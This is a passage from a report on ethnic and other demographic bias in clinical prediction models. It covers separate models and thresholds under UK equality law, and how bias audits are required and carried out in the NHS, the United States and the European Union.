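Licoppe and colleagues warn of missed or delayed admissions, but their figures also show a benefit. Among Black patients in the test data, the version with race missed about 735 more admissions than the version without it, but raised about 775 fewer false alarms. Which version is better depends on why the hospital admitted 43% of White patients and 29% of Black patients. If the Black patients were less seriously ill, including race makes the estimates slightly more accurate. If doctors sent home Black patients whom they would have admitted had they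 been White, including race trains the model to repeat that. Researchers cannot settle this from the records, because the outcome label is the doctors' own decision.

Ethnicity is easier to defend as an input when the outcome does not depend on a clinician's choice, as with a heart attack, and when researchers have estimated its effect in the population the model will be used on. The ethnicity adjustment in American kidney-function equations did not meet the second condition in Britain.

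### Separate models

A developer can go further and train a separate model for each group. In a national study of people with COVID-19, Allery and colleagues built 104 models to predict heart disease and stroke within a year, for broad and detailed ethnic groups, and compared them with one model for everyone.

The separate models for each group mostly ranked patients about as well as the single model, with similar net benefit and somewhat better calibration. They improved AUROC by about 2% for African patients and 6% for Arab patients, though the gain for Arab patients varied between 2% and 10%. Choosing inputs by machine learning, instead of reusing those in QRISK3, improved AUROC by 3% on average, which for most groups was more than the gain from a separate model.

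Some models also identified unexpected risk factors, such as osteoporosis in Gypsy and Irish Traveller patients. This finding may be unreliable, because most people recorded as Gypsy or Irish Traveller in NHS data chose a different category in the census.

Training a separate model for each group can widen a gap, because each model learns from fewer patients. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus trained separate models for men and women on Dutch GP records. These models predicted dementia and hospital readmission no better than a single model did, and the differences in error rates between the sexes grew, especially for dementia.

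### Separate thresholds and the Equality Act

A clinic can flag one group at a lower score without changing the model. If the model underestimates that group's risk, the lower threshold corrects the error. For example, if deaf patients with a real risk of 12% score 8%, flagging them from about 7% offers them treatment at the same real risk as everyone else. If the scores are accurate, a lower threshold means treating some people in one group while people in another group at the same risk go untreated.

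NICE already uses thresholds that differ by ethnicity. It defines obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more for most adults but 27.5 for people with a South Asian, Chinese, other Asian, Middle Eastern, Black African or African-Caribbean family background, because they develop diabetes and related illnesses at a lower weight.

The legal risk is direct discrimination, which the Equality Act 2010 defines as treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. Good intentions are no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that a council had discriminated against a man by charging him to swim while letting a woman of the same age in free because she was a pensioner. For most characteristics, direct discrimination cannot be justified as proportionate, whereas indirect discrimination can.

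| Characteristic | Are different thresholds lawful? |
|---|---|
| Age | Yes, if they are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| Disability | Yes, if they favour disabled people; treating someone worse because of disability is unlawful |
| Race or sex | Not if they amount to less favourable treatment, unless a specific exception or positive action applies |

A clinic might offer a weight-loss programme to an Asian patient with a body mass index of 28 but refuse it to a white patient with the same figure. The clinic would argue that it had treated nobody less favourably, because the Act compares people in materially similar circumstances and the Asian patient has a higher risk of diabetes. The white patient could cite the *Roma Rights* case (2004), in which British officers at Prague airport had questioned Roma passengers more closely than others because Roma were more likely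 to claim asylum. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination even if the generalisation was true, since the law entitles people to be treated as individuals. The clinic might answer that every risk estimate is an average over similar people, whatever inputs it uses.

Lawyers could reasonably argue either side. These leading cases come from outside medicine, so we can only infer how a court would apply them to a clinical score. The Act has no general exception for clinical reasons, only narrow ones, such as one that lets a blood service refuse donors on a reasonable assessment of risk. Parliament may have left out a wider exception because it did not want one, or because it thought ordinary medical judgement did not need one.

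Section 158 of the Act, on positive action, offers a firmer legal basis. It lets an organisation take proportionate steps if it reasonably thinks that people who share a characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected with it or have different needs. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), the Supreme Court relied partly on this section in allowing a charity to reserve its housing for Orthodox Jews. A trust whose model misses more cancers in Black patients could argue that a lower threshold for them is such a step, and use its audit as evidence. The argument is strongest if the trust has tried to improve the model and has enough scans that no white patient loses one, and weak if scans are scarce and the scores are accurate. Section 158 is unlikely to cover a higher threshold meant to spare a group false alarms, because that withholds scans from people in the group.

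The same questions arise when ethnicity is an input. Some Black Caribbean men fall below the statin threshold on QRISK3 when white men with otherwise identical entries would reach it. A court would probably look at what each patient was offered, not at which stage of the calculation used ethnicity. The defence is again that the score is the best available estimate of each man's need.

*Eisai v NICE* (2007) suggests a safer course, in which a hospital warns clinicians that a model's scores run low for a group and leaves the decision to them. NICE had tied access to dementia drugs to scores on a test of memory and thinking, on which people with limited English or a learning disability could do badly for reasons other than dementia. The High Court found that NICE had not met its equality duties, and NICE told doctors not to rely on the score alone for such patients. A hospital's warning would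 likewise give patients an individual assessment, though busy clinicians may not apply it consistently.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

A restriction can apply to a group of patients, such as the second read that NICE requires when DERM assesses black or brown skin. The second read protects these patients from the model's unknown errors but makes their assessment slower. A restriction can instead apply to particular decisions, which avoids sorting patients by ethnicity. For example, the UK Kidney Association recommends measuring kidney function directly when a precise figure matters, such as before some cancer treatments or a kidney donation. This most helps the patients whose estimates are least accurate.

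Withdrawing a model makes sense when patients in some group would be better off without it and no restriction would protect them. Otherwise, withdrawal is levelling down. In the earlier example, a model helps doctors find twice as many cases in white patients but only slightly more in Black patients. Withdrawing it would close the gap, but doctors would miss 45 more of every 100 cases in white patients and 5 more of every 100 in Black patients. Keeping it only for white patients would mean still missing those 5 cases in Black patients, and would expose the trust to a claim of direct discrimination. The trust would do better to keep the model for everyone and have a clinician check the Black patients whom it clears.

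## How audits are done in the NHS, the United States and Europe

A hospital can't choose a remedy for bias until someone has measured it, but the standard NHS purchasing checks don't require this. A trust can complete them without seeing a model's results for any ethnic group, for women or for disabled people. EU law includes a duty to look for bias, but the EU has postponed it. The United States had placed duties on both hospitals and suppliers by 2025 and has since been weakening them.

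### Buying or building a model in the NHS

Each trust decides for itself which AI tools to use and is supposed to evaluate them, as Ahmed told Parliament in January 2026. Trusts often buy through a framework agreement, a list of approved suppliers and terms that spares each buyer a full tender. NHS Shared Business Services launched one worth £900 million in May 2026 that covers diagnostics and predictive analytics, according to Digital Health's *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework* (2026). The trust then works through some or all of these checks:

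| Check | Is it compulsory for a trust? | What it covers about patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | NHS England expects it | Accessibility for disabled users |
| Pre-Acquisition Questionnaire | NHS England's standard form for medical devices | Nothing in the August 2025 version |
| Clinical safety standards | Yes, by law | Any hazard to patients, including unequal errors if someone thinks of them |
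| NICE's evidence standards | No | Effects on inequality; steps the company took to reduce bias |
| NHS guidance on algorithmic bias | No | Whether the data include enough people from each group |
| Equality impact assessment | No set form in England, but the equality duty applies | Likely effects on each protected group |
| Algorithmic transparency record | No; central government must publish them | Make-up of the data; known risks |

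*Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, NHS England's guidance for buyers and suppliers, sets out the main national check. The check covers five areas: clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. These do not include accuracy in different groups of patients. The supplier fills in a form and specialists at the trust review it. NHS England's suggested reviewers include clinical safety officers, information governance managers and cyber security managers, but no statistician or equality lead.

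In February 2026 NHS England issued a new form with a quarter fewer questions. Concentric Health, which makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment, has published its answers in *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*. The answers most relevant to patient groups cover web accessibility and the NHS standard for communicating with disabled people. Concentric's product is neither AI nor a medical device, so suppliers of prediction models may face further questions.

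NHS England tells trusts not to write their own versions of the DTAC form but lets them make extra requests on matters the form does not cover. A trust can therefore ask for results by ethnicity, sex and disability. A trust that builds its own model must also meet the DTAC standards, though it can rely on its internal checks instead of a separate assessment. If it then offers the model to another NHS body, even for free, it takes on a manufacturer's duty to supply the paperwork.

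Suppliers of medical devices also complete a purchase questionnaire. The August 2025 version, NHS England's *Pre-Acquisition Questionnaire (PAQ Form)* (2025), has questions on safety marking, spare parts, decontamination and disposal, but none on how well the device works in any group of patients. A supplier who signs it agrees that the trust may rely on the answers and seek redress if they are wrong, and the same would have applied to an answer about sensitivity by ethnic group. NHS England updated the questionnaire in May 2026, according to its *Pre-acquisition questionnaire (PAQ form)*.

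Two clinical safety standards come closer to addressing bias. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce hazards to patients, and DCB0160 requires the trust to do the same for its own use of the product, even if another trust has already assessed it. A clinical safety officer could record "misses more cancers in Black patients" as a hazard, and the trust would then have to show what it had done about it. But the officer would first need to suspect the problem, and nothing in the purchasing forms would prompt them to.

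Checking a product as installed can reveal faults that checking the underlying formula would miss. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a code-mapping error in software for QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, meant clinicians had to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients.

### What the optional guidance covers

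NICE's evidence standards framework describes the evidence that a digital product should have before the NHS adopts it. HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data driven tech* (2022) reported that NICE included a standard headed "consider health and care inequalities and bias mitigation" when it extended the framework to AI. NICE expects companies that claim to reduce inequality to support the claim, or to supply a plan for collecting evidence if the product is at an early stage. Companies selling AI should also describe how they designed the product to reduce bias. A company could meet this expectation by explaining how it balanced its training data, without disclosing how many cases the model misses in any group.

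The AI and Digital Regulations Service tells buyers to review a product against the standards in NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, especially when NICE has issued no guidance on the product. The framework states that meeting the standards does not mean NICE has assessed or endorsed a product, so a company cannot present its own as approved on that basis.

The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All developers' guidance* also includes a page on avoiding algorithmic bias, last updated in November 2023. The page is labelled best practice and not legally required. Under the guidance, developers should consider whether their data contain enough information on different population groups, whether important entries are missing, and whether labelling could introduce bias. They should also test the model on data from systems not used to build it. The page recommends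 technical tools to test for bias, but it sets no minimum number of patients per group and does not tell developers to publish the results.

NHSX's older *A Buyers Guide to AI in Health and Care* had ten headline questions, including whether the supplier's performance claims were valid and whether the product would work in practice, but no separate question on patient groups. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published standard questions and scoring criteria for buying medical technology in its *Value based procurement national standard guidance for medical technology*. The stated aims are better outcomes, lower total costs and long-term benefits for the health system. A scored question on results by patient group would probably change suppliers' behaviour more than any of the voluntary guidance, because suppliers without results would lose marks and sometimes contracts.

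Equality impact assessments should fill the gap that the purchasing forms leave, but the government expects each organisation to assess its own initiatives. It had not assessed how the growing use of AI across the NHS affects equality, according to a written answer from January 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NHS England decided that its Federated Data Platform, software that brings together data from across the NHS, did not need an assessment because it is a data platform and not a clinical service, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). That is defensible as long as someone assesses each tool that runs on the platform. Under this approach, if 50 trusts buy the same model, each should assess it, though few will have enough patients to measure its performance in the smaller ethnic groups.

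Algorithmic transparency records are short public descriptions of the algorithms that government bodies use to make or support decisions. Central government departments and some national bodies that deal with the public have to publish them, but hospital trusts do not. The template has fields for how the model performs, which sensitive characteristics the data contain, how complete and representative the data are, and what risks the organisation has identified. An organisation can fill in all of these without giving results for any demographic group.

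### Whether trusts carry out the checks

Nobody publishes a count of bias audits in the NHS, so the best evidence concerns the clinical safety standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. The 178 that could say how many digital tools they used reported 14,747 installations in total.

In the median organisation, 25.6% of the tools had the safety documents that the law requires from both the manufacturer and the user. Across all the tools for which organisations gave figures, 17.3% had both sets of documents and 70.1% had neither. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance and sixteen reported none. The counts are rough because organisations seem to have understood the question differently. Three provider trusts said they used three digital tools each, while another reported 1,115. Many of the tools are not prediction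 models, and some may be safe despite missing documents. But if trusts have no record of a compulsory safety check for most of their software, they are unlikely to have done an optional bias audit on many of their models.

No central body monitors compliance with the safety standards, according to Oskrochi and colleagues. The government does not hold figures on how many contracts have gone to suppliers that fail DTAC, according to a written answer published by Parallel Parliament. NHS England is considering a central store for DTAC documents, which would at least let people look up a product.

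Replies from individual trusts show how they see their obligations. When asked how it ensured the ethical and responsible use of AI, Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust said that it did a full DTAC assessment for every digital purchase, including a data protection assessment and clinical safety cases, and that it had so far chosen products already "tried and tested within the NHS". This is a sensible way to avoid unreliable software, but a model that worked in a trust with few Black patients may not have been properly tested on them. Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Trust reported in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that it had no committee reviewing AI and did not use AI in clinical care. The requester had asked about audits of financial, clinical and operational impact, but not about equality.

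National programmes have done better. The AI in Health and Care Award, which funded AI tools for four years until 2024, paid for evaluations of safety, accuracy, effectiveness, value and four other subjects. HTN's *NHSE highlights challenges with AI evaluations* (2024) reports that NHS England's lessons from the evaluations included the potential for bias and variation between sites. Equality was not a separate subject, but evaluators examined whether each tool met the needs of the local population.

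### Standards for research papers and datasets

Trusts rarely test models themselves, so they depend on published studies. International groups of researchers have written three sets of standards to guide developers and reviewers on what these studies should contain.

**STANDING Together** (2024) makes 29 recommendations about data, which more than 350 people from 58 countries helped to develop. Dataset creators should document who is in the data, who is missing, how staff recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and any known biases. People who use the dataset to build a model should decide in advance which groups might be at risk of harm, compare the model's performance between them, and report what they could not test. Of the documents in this section, it comes closest to instructions for a bias audit.

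TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Under it, researchers should describe known health inequalities relevant to the model, any steps they took to make it fair, and whether they measured the outcome in the same way in every group. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Subgroup results would have exposed many of the problems in the studies described earlier, but a company that sells a model without publishing a paper does not have to complete the checklist.

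PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people who judge published studies, such as reviewers and buyers. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it, grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. "Bias" here mostly means a flaw in a study's methods that makes the model look better than it is. A study could have a low risk of bias in this sense while showing that the model works badly for women. It covers fairness mainly through the questions on whether the data and outcome suit the people the model is intended for.

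All three are voluntary, although journals can require a checklist before publication. They are also too recent for there to be much evidence on whether researchers follow them. The review of 45 prominent papers, none of which evaluated a fairness measure, used a search from November 2023, before any of the three appeared, so it provides a baseline for judging them.

### What an audit costs

The most detailed account of the work an audit involves comes from Stanford's hospital in California. In 2022 a team there reported on two models that predicted which patients would die within about a year. Doctors wanted to use the predictions to decide which patients to talk to about their end-of-life wishes. Waiting a year to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if each patient died, and counted "no" as a positive case. The team offered chocolates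 to the doctors it asked.

The audits, done in three settings, took an average of about 115 hours of staff time each. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, contacting doctors for their answers took 24, and setting up the incentives took another 24. The doctors spent only about 9 hours answering. The team thought it could repeat the exercise in 75 hours. The audits took 8 to 10 months to complete because staff had other work and several departments had to release data. Better software has probably shortened the analysis since then, but it does less to speed up permissions or doctors' replies.

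In cancer wards, one model flagged 27% of all the patients whom doctors had marked as positive, but none of 13 Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other". With so few men, the true rate for this group could still be as high as 25%, so the gap might be small. The team also could not rule out that the doctors, rather than the model, had misjudged them. All ten clinicians and programme leads who saw the results said that performance by group would affect their decision to use a model. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data.

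The median NHS provider trust in the study by Oskrochi and colleagues reported 49 digital tools. If ten of them were prediction models, auditing each once at Stanford's rate would take one person about seven months, and the trust would have to repeat the audits as suppliers released new versions. A national audit of a widely used model, done once on pooled records, would take far less work per trust.

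### The care-management audit at UC Davis

The University of California, Davis, has published a fuller procedure, BE-FAIR, which covers how staff use a model as well as its accuracy. Care managers there use the admissions model described earlier to choose which patients to telephone. A team of specialists in population health, equity and information technology met for two years. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* sets out nine steps. The first steps are to choose the team and study how the health system has treated local communities. The team then splits the data by group, selects the model's inputs and measures performance. The last steps cover outreach to patients, monitoring, and causes beyond the model, such as poverty.

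The team tested the model on 114,311 patients, after excluding the 21.6% of the original group whose score, race, gender or address-based measure was missing. The table shows the results for unplanned admissions among patients above the cut-off of 60.

| Group | Patients admitted within a year | Admissions the model flagged (sensitivity) | Flagged patients who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 39.2% | 20.1% |
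| Black | 8.9% | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 30.0% | 20.5% |
| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 46.2% | 26.0% |
| Healthiest quarter of neighbourhoods | 3.0% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

A third of the Black patients the model flagged were admitted, compared with a fifth of the White patients it flagged, even though its higher sensitivity for Black patients seems to favour them. Part of that difference reflects Black patients' higher admission rate. The rest fits the earlier finding that Black patients had a higher real risk than White patients with the same score. If the team had corrected the scores by race, care managers could have used the same number of calls to reach more of the people who were about to be admitted.

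The team kept the cut-off, mainly because outreach staff could not handle more patients, and changed the outreach instead. Staff called at different times of the month after patients explained that other demands made it hard to answer. They also took training on mistrust and cultural differences, and got a standard text to tell patients that a model had selected them. The team regularly reports the model's performance to an oversight committee. These changes are sensible, and an audit of scores alone would not have suggested them. However, the paper does not show whether they altered who received help, so its claim that BE-FAIR improved fairness is based on the process, not on measured results. The team thinks other health systems could do the statistical part with a part-time analyst, but the two years of meetings would be harder for a small hospital to copy.

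### United States: two rules and their retreat

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every American hospital. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. From May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

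The rule does not require hospitals to calculate anything, and they only have to look for tools that use those inputs. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital could have left it out of its search. The general ban would still have applied, but only after someone had discovered the problem would it have been of use. The rule makes most sense as a response to adjustments like the race term in kidney equations.

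The second rule required companies with federally certified electronic record systems to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, starting in January 2025. These included whether race or sex was an input, how well the training data represented the intended patients, how the developer had tried to make the tool fair, and measures of its validity and fairness in testing. The rule had wide reach because hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts to their federal payments. It had two large gaps. Developers could mark some items, such as the results of outside tests, as unavailable, and they did not have to supply the facts for tools that a hospital had obtained elsewhere.

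Since 2025 the federal government has moved away from both. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which is how most biased models do harm. That October a federal court in Mississippi set aside the parts of the Section 1557 rule that treated discrimination over gender identity as sex discrimination. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement to supply the 31 facts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026), written in late November 2026, still describes federal requirements as being narrowed.

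Runquist proposes that health systems write the requirements into their own decisions and contracts. The article, addressed to hospital leaders, offers a checklist for an equity audit before purchase, sample contract clauses and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as an input. It also proposes a lighter version for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients. Runquist acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients. However, contract terms depend on bargaining power. A large university hospital can refuse to buy a model that lacks results by group, but a rural hospital with only one available supplier probably cannot.

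### European Union: a strict duty that has not started

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on developers. For "high-risk" systems, they must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system. They must examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. Their technical file must give the system's accuracy overall and for specific groups, and the user instructions must include performance for specific groups where appropriate.

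In the EU, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine the device before sale. EU device rules require this examination for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including many tools that a British company could certify for itself. Team-NB's *Questionnaire* (2024), from the European association of notified bodies, lists the questions on AI that assessors expect companies to answer.

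Developers may have no right to use the ethnicity data they need for an audit. The Act also lets them process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The British condition for monitoring equality has a similar purpose but is not limited to AI. Neither provision helps when nobody recorded the characteristic. Some EU countries, including France, collect little or no data on ethnicity, so a developer there may be able to test only by sex and age.

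None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Models already on sale by then will generally have to comply only if the developer changes them significantly, although public authorities' systems have a later deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a separate revision of device law that would remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. If that becomes law, the duty to test these devices for bias will depend on what the EU writes into the device rules.

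Hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them and report serious problems. Public hospitals will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a system for one of the named high-risk uses, such as triage. That assessment resembles a British equality impact assessment, but the hospital will have to notify the regulator of the result. It will not cover most systems that read scans, because they are classed as high-risk as medical devices, not under a named use.

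British trusts could benefit from the EU rules even though the rules do not apply to them. If a company also sells its model in Germany, its technical file will eventually include accuracy figures by group. A trust can ask for those figures now and require in the contract that the company disclose them later.

### Who tests, who sees the result and who can act

| | England | United States | European Union |
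|---|---|---|---|
| Who must look for bias | The NHS body using the model | Hospitals with federal funding, for tools that use race, sex or similar inputs | The developer of a high-risk system |
| Must they calculate results by group? | Only if that is a reasonable step in the circumstances | No | Yes, for groups relevant to the system's use |
| Who sees the results | The NHS body, and the public if it publishes them or someone requests them | Clinicians, if the supplier gives them to the record system's users | Notified bodies, regulators and, in part, hospitals |
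| Who can act | Courts, the equality regulator, and the trust through its contract | The health department, which can ultimately stop funding | National regulators, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In retreat | Postponed |

The English duty falls on the organisation with the least access to the model, though it holds the records of the patients the model is used on. The EU duty falls on the developer, who can correct the model but may never see how it performs in a particular hospital. Neither arrangement works well without the other party's information. An NHS trust has a stronger legal reason to ask for results today than a German hospital has under the AI Act, but no English regulator routinely checks whether it has asked.

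In all three systems, patients see the least information about audits. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that health organisations publish a record for each important clinical AI system, naming the supplier, the purpose and the person accountable, and summarising the local tests and the results for different groups. The record would also include complaints, corrections and significant problems in particular groups. This would go further than the British transparency records, which trusts do not have to publish and which can leave out results by group. Some of the smallest counts would have to be withheld under privacy rules, and companies would object to publishing figures that their competitors do not. But if trusts published in a common format, a trust with 40 Bangladeshi stroke patients could combine its results with those of neighbouring trusts, which might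 provide enough data to show whether the model works for this group.
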